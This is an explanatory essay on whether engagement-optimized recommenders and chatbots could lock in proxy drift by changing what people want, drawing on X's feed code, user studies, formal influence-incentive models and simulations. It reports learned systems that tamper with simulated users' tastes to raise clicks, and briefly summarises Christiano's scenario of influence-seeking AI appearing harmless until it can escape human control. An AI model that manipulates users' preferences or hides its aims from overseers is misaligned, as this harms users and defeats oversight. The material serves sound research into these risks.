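# Could AI systems make proxy drift permanent by changing what people want?

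## The argument in outline: proxies, changing preferences and lock-in

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks what each user of a service sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video on a streaming site or the products on a shop's front page. Companies usually tune these systems to raise a number they can measure, which can diverge from what users care about. When this happens, people tend to notice and complain, and sometimes the company fixes at least part of the problem. One worry about AI is that, even if no AI system seeks power, recommender systems and chatbots that companies tune in a similar way might also change what people want, so widely that the complaints fade and nobody fixes anything.

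### One feed and its proxy

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), about 42 million people use the platform each day and write about 400 million posts, and each person reads a few hundred of them. The company wants to keep users entertained so that they stay and see advertisements. Engineers can't use that goal directly to choose which post to show each person at a given moment, so they need something they can measure.

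*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the 2025 version of X's feed works. The software gathers around 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models predict how the user would react to each one. Filters drop posts that are stale, unsafe or already familiar to the user, and a last step mixes in advertisements.

The ranking itself is a short sum. In the description that X (2026) published with its May 2026 code, a model estimates the probability that the user will like a post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, follow its author and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

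$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

These actions are all forms of engagement, meaning measured use of a service, which also includes clicks, watch time and return visits. The company chooses the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in the 2023 version a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

Suppose the model predicts that a patient explanation of the town budget has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply. For an insult aimed at the mayor, it predicts 4%, 1% and 5%. Counting only those three terms, the explanation scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205, and the insult scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.675 = 0.705. The insult ranks higher even if every reply to it is a complaint. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, the scores become 0.12 and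 0.28, and the insult still ranks higher.

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people care about. Alfie Lamerton, who works on long-lasting societal risks at Formation Research, calls it "a proxy for preference, not preference itself" in *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*. Engagement usually matches preference, since people do click on things that interest them. Proxy drift is the growing gap between what a proxy rewards and what people care about as a system optimizes the proxy harder. For example, a crude model that looks for posts likely to draw replies will mostly find posts worth answering. A better model with a bigger pool to search will also find posts that draw replies for other reasons.

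The formula takes some account of displeasure, because X gives negative weights to the predicted chance that a user will block or mute an author or report the post. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, negative feedback also carried a high weight in the 2023 code, so users could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they disliked. The article adds that platforms often adjust such weights.

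These are small, everyday versions of objection and correction, the two ideas on which the whole argument depends. An objection is a judgement that a system serves people badly, held strongly enough to support changing it. Correction means replacing or restricting a proxy after people notice that it has failed. Muting one account is much weaker than an objection in this sense, but both depend on the user minding. If users stop minding, the penalty terms shrink toward zero and the rest of the score works as before.

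Attempts to correct a proxy can also fail. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking in a simulation fitted to posts about the 2024 US election, and found that changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure that posts from low-credibility sources received, and sometimes increased it. A different kind of rule, which held back a post until the model predicted enough replies and quotes, did reduce the extra exposure. The live platform might behave differently from the simulation.

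Outsiders can inspect only part of this system. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running code depends on a model, list or setting missing from the release, and the parts that control ranking and filtering were among the hardest to examine. Researchers who want to know how well the feed serves people mostly have to measure this from outside.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online work platform for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed and hid them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered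 questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The tweets from followed accounts reflect the user's own choice of accounts, so comparing the two sets gives a rough picture of what the ranking adds.

Overall, people rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in a plain chronological feed, but they rated the algorithm's political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's picks also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets, and the political ones left readers feeling worse about the other political side. Yet Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that the engagement-ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. So the algorithm did well on the proxy, but by people's stated preferences it was barely better than a chronological feed overall and worse for political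 tweets.

The gap is modest, and what people say they want is an imperfect measure too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

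In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later found a sharper mismatch using a different measure. They studied 715 US users of X in autumn 2024, using a language model to label which of 19 basic human values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed. They then compared the labels with the values participants said they held. Posts from accounts that participants followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the correlation for the values that the feed amplified was −0.15. The mismatch was mostly among Democrats (−0.23, against −0.04 for Republicans), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

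Replies may explain part of this. Participants liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats on average replied to posts that did not, and X weights replies heavily. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the feed then shows them more such posts, though they say nobody has yet tested this causally.

Each study took its measurements at a single point in time, and the two used different measures. They show a gap between proxy and preference on one platform. Drift means that this gap grows as the ranking improves, and testing for that would require repeating the same measurements over time.

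### Christiano's slow catastrophe

The best-known statement of the fear that AI could make proxy drift permanent is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Part I starts from the observation that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A campaign trying to win a voter's support can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone helping the same voter figure out whether the candidate deserves support has no comparable measure of success, so the helper has to understand what they are doing. Machine learning widens this difference because it lets people try a huge number of strategies for the measurable goal.

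Christiano expects society to use this power by building proxies for what people care about, and expects those proxies to diverge from it over time. Law enforcement will drive down complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. Legislation will seem to address real problems, eventually by "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems" and through increasingly convincing stories about where the world is going.

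In this account, people can correct the problem "for a while" by recognizing it, improving the proxy and adding ad hoc restrictions. Then the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to repair, so repair itself has to rely on trial and error, with some easily measured goal of its own. After that, the combined optimization of millions of systems with simple goals works against large-scale attempts at reform. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer for a while, informed observers disagree about whether things are going well, and there may never be a moment when everyone recognizes that something has gone wrong.

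Complexity and competition cause most of the harm in that story. But suppressed complaints and damaged perception are especially important because they take away people's means of correcting the other problems. Neither requires anyone's wants to change. A citizen who believes false crime figures would still object on learning the truth. The argument about changing preferences adds the possibility that the citizen knows the true figures and no longer minds. Christiano mentions manipulation, which is close to this idea, but he doesn't develop it.

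Part II of the essay deals with influence-seeking AI, meaning a system that tries to gain or keep power, whatever its task. Such systems would make themselves useful and look harmless until they could survive a breakdown of human control, which could come suddenly. Christiano expects this problem to interact with the one in Part I, but that one could arise without any influence-seeking system. A video app that maximizes watch time, for example, could contribute to it without seeking power. The essay is a forecast in story form, without data, and Christiano remarks that none of its concerns are new.

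### Preferences that the system helps to make

Suppose a works canteen counts the bowls of soup it sells. Saltier soup sells slightly better, so the cook gradually adds salt. After a year, the regulars find ordinary soup bland. When the canteen surveys them, they sincerely say they like the soup, though they would have sent it back a year earlier. The canteen now satisfies preferences it helped create. Economists call preferences endogenous when they come partly from the system meant to serve them.

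Lamerton gives an online version with an invented user, Alice, who mildly prefers blue to green when she joins a platform. She engages a bit more with blue posts, so the feed shows her more of them, including more extreme ones. Her preference may harden, and she may forget the details of what green was like. That would make it harder for her to object, because objecting usually requires some idea of an alternative.

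The same difficulty affects the Twitter experiment. Milli and colleagues used the accounts people follow as a baseline for deliberate choice, but they point out that people are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. Over the years, the ranking therefore influences the baseline too.

An induced preference shift is a change in what someone wants that would not have happened without the system. Because tastes change for many reasons, identifying such a shift requires a comparison with similar people who had less exposure to the system or none. The shift may be followed by reversion, the return of earlier preferences once exposure ends or weakens, as when a canteen regular spends the summer elsewhere and comes back to find the soup too salty.

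### Lock-in and the five links

Lamerton uses "lock-in" broadly for any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time. The argument about preferences depends on a narrower sense, in which a state persists because something has disabled the forces that would change it. The soup example would come close if every kitchen in the country salted the soup the same way, so that no regular ever spent a summer away from it and no cook remembered the old recipe.

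Permanence separates a serious harm from an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Countries put lead in petrol for decades, which did great harm to people's health, and then took it out. Proxy drift that people can still reverse would be a similar kind of harm. It could spoil much of public life and deserve a strong response, but later generations could still notice it and choose differently. The drift would be existential only if it outlasted every attempt to undo it, or led to a world in which nobody tried.

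The full argument therefore has five links, and the sections that follow test them in turn.

1. Optimization rewards changing users. If a user with somewhat different tastes would produce a higher score, a system able to shift tastes can gain by doing so. This is an influence incentive: a feature of a system's objective that makes changing the user a way to score higher. Formal models can show when one exists.
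2. Users do change. An incentive achieves nothing if people's wants barely respond, or respond for a week and then revert.
3. The changes weaken objections. Wanting more of something and approving of the system that supplies it are separate attitudes, and a person can spend more hours on an app while resenting it more.
4. Without objections, no correction comes. Rival companies, courts, researchers and people who never used the system would all have to leave the proxy alone as well.
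5. The state persists. New generations, outside cultures and plain boredom would all have to fail to bring the objections back.

If each link had an even chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. The even chances are arbitrary, but they show why strong evidence for a single link, such as a well-run experiment on feeds, raises the total less than one might expect. Christiano's story doesn't depend on this chain. Even if people's wants turned out to be very hard to shift, complexity and competition could still block correction while the public objected loudly.

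## Why optimizing for engagement can reward changing the user

The canteen cook in the soup example could change the regulars' taste in two ways. A cook who looks only at this week's sales changes it as a side effect. A cook who plans ahead changes it on purpose, accepting some returned bowls in the first month because they have worked out that a year of salty soup will leave the regulars unable to enjoy anyone else's.

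A recommender system's influence on its users can be accidental or incentivized. It is accidental when the system ranks for the next click and happens to shift users' tastes. It is incentivized when changing users raises the system's later reward and the process that shapes the system responds to that gain. Accidental influence could push tastes in any direction, including one that loses the company money, while incentivized influence pushes them toward whatever scores best, and probably pushes harder as the system improves.

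### Predictable users and profitable users

An exchange under Nora Ammann's online essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* shows why the distinction matters. Ammann notes that some firms can change the people whose behaviour they predict. Other firms can improve their predictions only by learning more from past data, but these firms can also steer people toward more predictable behaviour. Since accurate predictions bring in money, for instance through advertising, Ammann expects the steering to make people's values simpler and more alike. For example, an AI assistant might improve its success rate by narrowing someone's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries.

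A commenter who co-wrote *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) objected that predictable users don't always earn a system the highest reward. A system could score higher with a user whose wants change constantly, as long as almost anything it shows them earns a high reward. Someone restless enough to click on nearly everything, for example, is hard to predict but easy to engage. The commenter added that most recommender systems are myopic, meaning they pick the item most likely to get engagement right now, and their objective doesn't include how predictable the user will be next month. Clickbait gets a click now and may make later behaviour less predictable. Myopic systems can still make everyone's viewing more alike, which the commenter compared to the arrival of television, which changed how people consumed information even though no television set was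 optimizing for that.

The commenter worried mostly about systems that optimize over many steps, and thought the problem would remain even if the company had only good intentions. Nobody knows how to specify which changes in a person's values are acceptable, so a system trained for long-term results while interacting with people can also gain from causing unacceptable ones. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that the answer depends on what counts as part of the optimizer. A ranking model may optimize only for the next click while the company keeps whichever models make money.

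### The user as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over a series of steps. Engineers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed rule assigns a reward. For a recommender system, the action is what to show and the reward might be a click. The user is part of the world, so the system's actions can change the user's tastes. But a fixed reward rule can't reflect a change in how the user judges the same things.

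Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add that place. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the outside world, such as which videos are available.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states. Each $\theta$ covers whatever in the person affects their judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
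- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state after an action.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the value that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ puts on one step. There is one such function for every $\theta$.

Two versions of the same person can therefore disagree about the same recommendation, and any objective has to settle whose judgement counts. The real-time reward objective uses the judgement of the person as they are at each moment:

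$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. This objective is one of eight that Carroll and colleagues compare, but it is roughly what a recommender system optimizes when engineers train it by reinforcement learning on clicks, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

Saying that a system influenced someone also requires a comparison. For Carroll and colleagues, a system influences a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every strategy that maximizes it has this effect.

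Their main example concerns a user called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. The first showing costs 100, because the original Bob judges it. By the next step Bob is a believer, and he values the same content at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, which agrees with the break-even point in the paper, then showing conspiracies at every one of $H$ steps earns

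$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

| Horizon | Always show conspiracies | Do nothing | Always show, by the original Bob's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 steps | +100 | 0 | −300 |
| 10 steps | +800 | 0 | −1,000 |

The last column applies a penalty of 100 at every step because the original Bob wouldn't want such content even if he later came to believe it. A system that looks one step ahead leaves Bob alone. At two steps, converting him breaks even, and at any longer horizon the best strategy is to convert him and keep him converted. The system can learn this strategy without a concept of belief or a plan to spread conspiracy theories, as long as it has enough experience to detect that an early loss tends to precede larger gains.

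Carroll and colleagues chose values that a researcher might plausibly get by asking Bob in each state how he rates each outcome. One could object that if Bob truly dreads becoming a believer, his first loss should be far larger than 100 and should grow with the length of time he would spend as one. They answer that the believing Bob could then raise his own numbers to make sure the conversion happens, and the two Bobs could keep raising their numbers forever.

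Someone could also accept the arithmetic but deny that it is a problem, since Bob ends up satisfied. That defence requires adding up satisfaction over time and comparing an earlier self's feelings with a later self's. Philosophers dispute both steps, so the mathematics alone can't settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues tell the same story about an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired person into feeling energized, and there the influence may look welcome. Bob's example still shows that an ordinary-looking objective can reward changing the user.

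They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states, where one available action moves the person permanently from the original state to the other. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after that action than the best average it can earn without ever taking it, then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon. The proof doesn't establish how long the horizon must be, which depends on how much reward the system gives up to influence the person and how much it gains afterwards.

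Short horizons prevent some kinds of influence but encourage others. A system that adds up rewards over only three steps can't learn a strategy that takes ten. But in another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets a click today and leaves the user disillusioned with the whole service. A system with a one-step horizon picks the clickbait every time, while a system with a longer horizon mostly avoids it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. So a company that switches from counting clicks to measuring loyalty over months removes one reason to mislead its users, but may add a reason to cultivate their habits.

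### Simulated systems that learned the shortcut

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed when the learner would come to act on it given enough training. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data an algorithm receives, caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a news service can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its readers better, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Training the system on one click at a time usually hides the incentive to change readers.

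Krueger and colleagues tested how reliably this incentive stays hidden. In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next turn. They set the agent to maximize only the present reward, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. Then they placed the same agent inside population-based training, which runs many copies at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings a little. With large populations, agents often started cooperating. The reward was the same, but selection had favoured copies that happened to have raised their own later rewards by cooperating.

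Even without selection among copies, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future reward. This is probably because an agent that mostly repeats its moves tends to cooperate right after cooperating, so it credits the current move with a point that the previous move earned.

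Krueger and colleagues next built a toy news service. It assumes that showing an article always raises the reader's interest in its topic, and that readers use the service more if they like the top article and less if they don't. A small neural network predicted which article each reader would click. When they trained 20 copies with population-based selection, accuracy rose sooner, and readers' interests moved faster and further. The audience also changed faster, and typically consisted of a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, selection produced less shift than ordinary training. In this simulation at least, the side effect grew as the predictor improved, as proxy drift requires.

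Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the simulation, so their result measures how much selection speeds up the shift and can't show that real readers respond this way. They also tried moving each learner between separate copies of the environment so that it can't benefit from its own earlier effects. This brought the failures in the simple tests down to nearly the normal level, but did not work well in the news service.

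Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, looked directly for incentivized influence. They compare a recommender system trained as usual with one trained the same way in a hypothetical world where recommendations can't affect tastes. By their definition, if the two systems would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the one trained as usual exploits what they call user tampering.

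In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a user receives 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "moderate left" user starts with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, 25% for a centrist one and 10% for a right-wing one. Each time the system shows a partisan user an article from the other side, that user becomes more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this much simplified rule on research that found exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

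A Q-learning system was trained on five simulated users and then run 10,000 times with each. In the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it switched mainly to right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user was now more eager to read. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom the simulation gave it no way to polarize. It followed the same three phases with partisan users it had not been trained on.

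A rough calculation shows why the detour can be worthwhile. Each right-wing article shown to the moderate-left user lowers the chance of a click by about 20 percentage points, so showing them for a quarter of the session loses around 1.5 clicks. Raising the click rate on left-wing articles from 30% to 40% over the last 15 recommendations recovers those clicks.

The gain from tampering was small, however. A crude strategy of recommending ten articles at random and then repeating the best-performing source earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because repeated training still settled on tampering when a mostly harmless strategy did about as well. The small gain may also be reassuring, since a company would lose little by giving it up, and a learner facing millions of inconsistent people might never detect it. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their Q-learner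 the advantage of a tiny, clean problem, partly because Q-learning provably converges on the best strategy there. They leave longer sessions, more complex simulated users and the large neural networks that companies use to future work. Like Krueger and colleagues, they wrote the users' response into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a learner can find such a shortcut if one exists.

### Tastes that drift without any planning

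Tastes may also narrow when a system does no more than accurately predict what users will like. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly by Facebook researchers, models a recommender that gives each item a score $s$ for a given user by matching a list of the item's features against a list of the user's inferred tastes. A logistic function $\sigma(s)$ turns the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item, and the recommender is more likely to show items with higher scores. After each round, it updates its estimate of the user's tastes to fit the user's response.

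The user moves as well. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that people lean slightly further toward things that already suit them and slightly further away from things that don't:

$$\pi(x) = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\, r(s), \qquad r(s) = K s\, e^{-s^2}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the true probability that the user likes item $x$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity. The factor $\alpha$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and $K \approx 2.33$ sets the scale. The drift $r(s)$ is zero when the user is indifferent to an item, grows with mild liking, and fades once the user's opinion is firm.

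For a user with $\gamma = 0.5$, the system predicts a 62% chance of liking at a score of 0.5, and the true chance is about 79%. At a score of −0.5, it predicts 38%, and the true chance is about 21%. Because the user likes more than predicted at the positive score and less than predicted at the negative one, the system moves its scores further from zero. The formula then applies to the new scores, so the user's preferences are again slightly more extreme than predicted.

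This process has only one resting point, a user with no preferences at all, and it is unstable. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that any initial leaning, however slight, makes the system's estimate of the user's tastes grow stronger every round, provided that the items vary along every dimension the system tracks, users drift in the assumed way, and nobody intervenes. If the item features are also uncorrelated with one another, every nonzero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign, so likes and dislikes both strengthen but no dislike turns into a liking. This fits "amplification" better than conversion, so Bob's story would need some other mechanism.

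In simulations with film and song ratings, the predicted chance of liking an item moved toward either 0 or 1, and a small group of items that suited the user's initial profile came to dominate recommendations. The selection narrowed faster when users were more sensitive and when the system concentrated on its top-scoring items instead of continuing to explore. The paper leaves open how quickly tastes diverge in general. Since the drift fades as opinions firm up, amplification could slow so much that it hardly matters over a human lifetime. A user who gets bored with repetition would also violate the central assumption.

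Facebook also ran a live experiment, which tested a remedy for the drift rather than the drift itself. The researchers selected users who had spent a week seeing feeds in which more than a quarter of the content was videos with borderline nudity, which broke no rules. For 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and another 37,000 served as a comparison. Over three weeks, the treated group saw less of this content and interacted up to 2% more with videos overall, so narrowing these users' feeds had reduced engagement. If that pattern is common, a firm that wants to raise its own proxy will sometimes undo accidental influence without being asked.

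Other models give users ways to resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) assumes that everyone has an innate opinion that keeps influencing them. Passive users settle somewhere between that opinion and what the system shows them, while users who gradually cut back their use return to where they started. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a follow-up that adds the influence of friends, finds that people who deliberately ignore some recommendations can eventually stop them from directly affecting their opinions. Both results depend on the innate opinion, which Kalimeris and colleagues leave out. Drift is reversible in these models because they assume the system can't change that opinion. If it can, a user who steps back returns to a different place. To resist, users must also notice the drift and mind it, which a very successful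 system might prevent.

Whether a runaway loop develops also depends on how users choose. Automated audits, in which software follows whatever a platform suggests, have found that the suggestions lead to more partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Records suggest that real people mostly reach such material by other routes, such as links from other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, explain the difference with a simulation in which users choose what they value instead of accepting every suggestion. Most people skip extreme content when it appears, and a system that learns from their choices can end up showing it less. The loop is therefore more plausible for people who already lean toward a kind of content than for everyone who comes across it.

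Engineers who ignore changes in users' tastes can also misjudge a remedy. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models users as growing attracted to what they see. It finds that if the calculation treats tastes as fixed, a penalty on harmful content may not change the best ranking.

### What deployed recommenders optimize

Whether any of this applies to a given service depends on which outcomes its system adds up and over what period. Predicting the next reaction is still common. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes the usual industry practice as training a model to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, then showing the items with the highest chance. X's weighted sum of reactions to a single post is a more elaborate version. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the code X released in January 2026 ranks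 posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the language model Grok-1. Engineers no longer specify by hand which features of a post matter, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, points out that any leanings toward particular content are now inside the trained model, which learned them from likes, replies and reposts. Outsiders can tell from the formula that the system looks about one step ahead, but not what the model has learned about influencing people.

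Several large services now reward their systems for longer-term results, and some of those rewards come close to rewarding a change in the user. *Impatient Bandits* describes work at Spotify that values recommendations for helping users form recurring "item-level listening habits". One model predicts whether a user will try something, and another predicts how strong the resulting habit will be. Someone who starts listening to a weekly history podcast may be delighted, but the system scores higher when a recommendation creates a habit the user would not otherwise have had, so this is an influence incentive in the plain sense.

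*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a similar system at Pinterest. It rewards recommendations that lead to deeper sessions and that get people using the service for purposes beyond their established interests, and it also accounts for signs of negative engagement. The system improved engagement and retention in live tests, and Pinterest has deployed it on several parts of its service.

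*GenRec* (2026), which describes a Netflix ranking system built on a large language model, warns that a model trained on immediate engagement might over-recommend binge-watching at the expense of discovery. The engineers therefore weight each training example using separate reward models, which estimate from historical data how strongly that kind of viewing is associated with members coming back, exploring more of the catalogue or staying engaged. They preferred this to full reinforcement learning because it is easier to deploy and maintain.

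Such a ranker doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations, as the simulated political recommender learned to do, but its weights give it advance credit for users' later behaviour. If a kind of show tends to bring people back, its weight rises whether the show satisfied an existing taste or created a new one, because historical correlations don't separate the two. The reward for exploring the catalogue works against narrowing, so the direction of the overall effect isn't obvious.

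Full reinforcement learning is also in use. *RecoMind* (2025) criticizes ordinary training for producing repetitive, narrow content and reports significant engagement gains from using reinforcement learning on a video streaming platform. Its system aims for satisfaction within one continuous visit. Such a system can learn to keep someone watching, but it has little time to change their tastes and then benefit from the change.

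Generative recommenders, which produce candidate items much as a language model produces words, can also take reward into account. In tests on data from the Chinese live-streaming platform Kuaishou, *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that engineers could shift the candidates toward business objectives either by reinforcement learning or by steering the model as it generates. Any incentive to influence users would come from the reward engineers attach, not from the generative design itself, and that reward is becoming easier to swap.

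Ammann's point about the boundary of the optimizer applies even to the myopic systems. Companies compare versions of a ranker on live users and keep the one with better numbers, a slower, human-run form of the selection that revealed hidden incentives to Krueger's agents. *Coarse-to-Fine Long-term Interest Modeling for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a test in which a short-video platform gave a new system to about 12 million users for two weeks and compared them with a control group of the same size. Time spent per user rose by 0.052%, or about two seconds for someone who watches for an hour, which the engineers counted as a significant improvement. Time spent rises whether a new version matches people's tastes better or makes them watch more compulsively, so repeated selection could favour either. A two-week test also misses any change that takes a year to increase viewing,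 so this kind of selection should favour quick effects on habits over a slow reshaping of what people want.

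## Experiments on recommendations, tastes and habits

Experiments on real services can measure how users respond, which the simulations had to assume. But what people watch or click can change for several reasons, most of which have little to do with what they want.

### Four reasons to watch something new

Suppose a streaming service starts putting Korean crime dramas on Ruth's front page, and by spring she watches two episodes a week. She may be watching because the dramas are new to her, because she has learned something about them, because she has formed a habit, or because her taste has changed.

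| What changed | Ruth's case | What to expect if the service stops recommending the dramas |
|---|---|---|
| Options | She would always have liked them but had never come across one | She watches the ones she already knows about and discovers few others |
| Information | She had seen the posters and expected to be bored, until a high predicted rating persuaded her to try one | She keeps watching, because she keeps the knowledge |
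| Habit | An episode has become part of her Sunday evening | She watches less as the routine weakens |
| Preference | She now wants dramas that she would have turned down a year ago, even if she had known all about them | She goes looking for them herself |

The last row is a full induced preference shift. Habit is a partial one, because it changes how much Ruth wants an episode tonight, regardless of what she thinks of the genre.

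An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly choosing who gets recommendations, later stopping them, waiting for habits to weaken, and then offering both groups the same films with equally good descriptions. Waiting alone isn't enough, because what people learned about the films can last as long as a change in preference. If people quickly return to their old behaviour, their preferences may still have changed and then reverted, but so brief a change matters little for permanence.

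### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some of a recommender's influence may be only on what people report. Psychologists call the pull of a number on a later judgement anchoring. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments on whether a recommender's predictions anchor how much people say they like something. In the first two, people watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) later wrote that research had shown that online recommendations significantly influence both ratings and economic behaviour. They treated the influence as a bias and looked for ways of displaying ratings that would reduce it.

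Someone who gives a dull programme 4 stars after seeing a prediction of 4.5 may really have enjoyed it more, or may have had only a vague impression and let the number decide the rating. Ratings given minutes after the programme show a change in stated liking, but not which of these caused it or whether the person would still give 4 stars a month later with no number in view.

Even so, it could mislead a system that learns from ratings. If the system predicts a 4.5 and this influences the viewer to give a 4, the prediction looks nearly right, and the system recommends more programmes of the same kind. This loop resembles the one Kalimeris and colleagues modelled, except that nobody's taste has to change.

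### Learning about films on MovieLens

MovieLens is a free, noncommercial website, founded in 1997, where people rate films and get personal recommendations but can't watch anything. Nobody there profits from steering users, so an experiment on the site measures what recommendations do when the service has no proxy to increase.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed 1,006 active users of a film recommendation site for about six months in 2021. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. From each group they randomly picked one film that the site could recommend, one that it would only mention and one that it would leave alone. To mention a film, the site showed its title and poster in a survey and asked what rating the user expected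 to give it and how sure they were. The survey left out the site's own prediction, which removed the most obvious anchor for users' answers. Films in the recommendation group could also appear in the survey, so comparing them with the mentioned films shows what a recommendation adds to a reminder that the film exists.

Among groups in which at least one film had come up, users watched about 1.2% of the films left alone, 1.4% of those assigned to be mentioned only and 3.2% of those assigned to be recommended. A looser measure, which counts any new rating as a viewing, gives 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. On both measures, recommending a film increased viewing more than only mentioning it.

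The surveys suggest why. Users were about one percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it, and about three points less likely if they were completely unsure of that guess rather than certain. Recommendations also raised the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 points from a base of 1.2%, while mentions had no such effect. A 2024 revision of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced consumers.

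But recommendations had only a small direct effect on beliefs. On average, a recommendation neither made users surer of their guess nor brought the guess closer to the site's prediction. It did both for users who had been very unsure, but the estimates imply that even the most unsure users' guesses moved only about a twentieth of a star closer. This probably understates the effect, because the researchers could ask again only about films the user hadn't gone on to watch.

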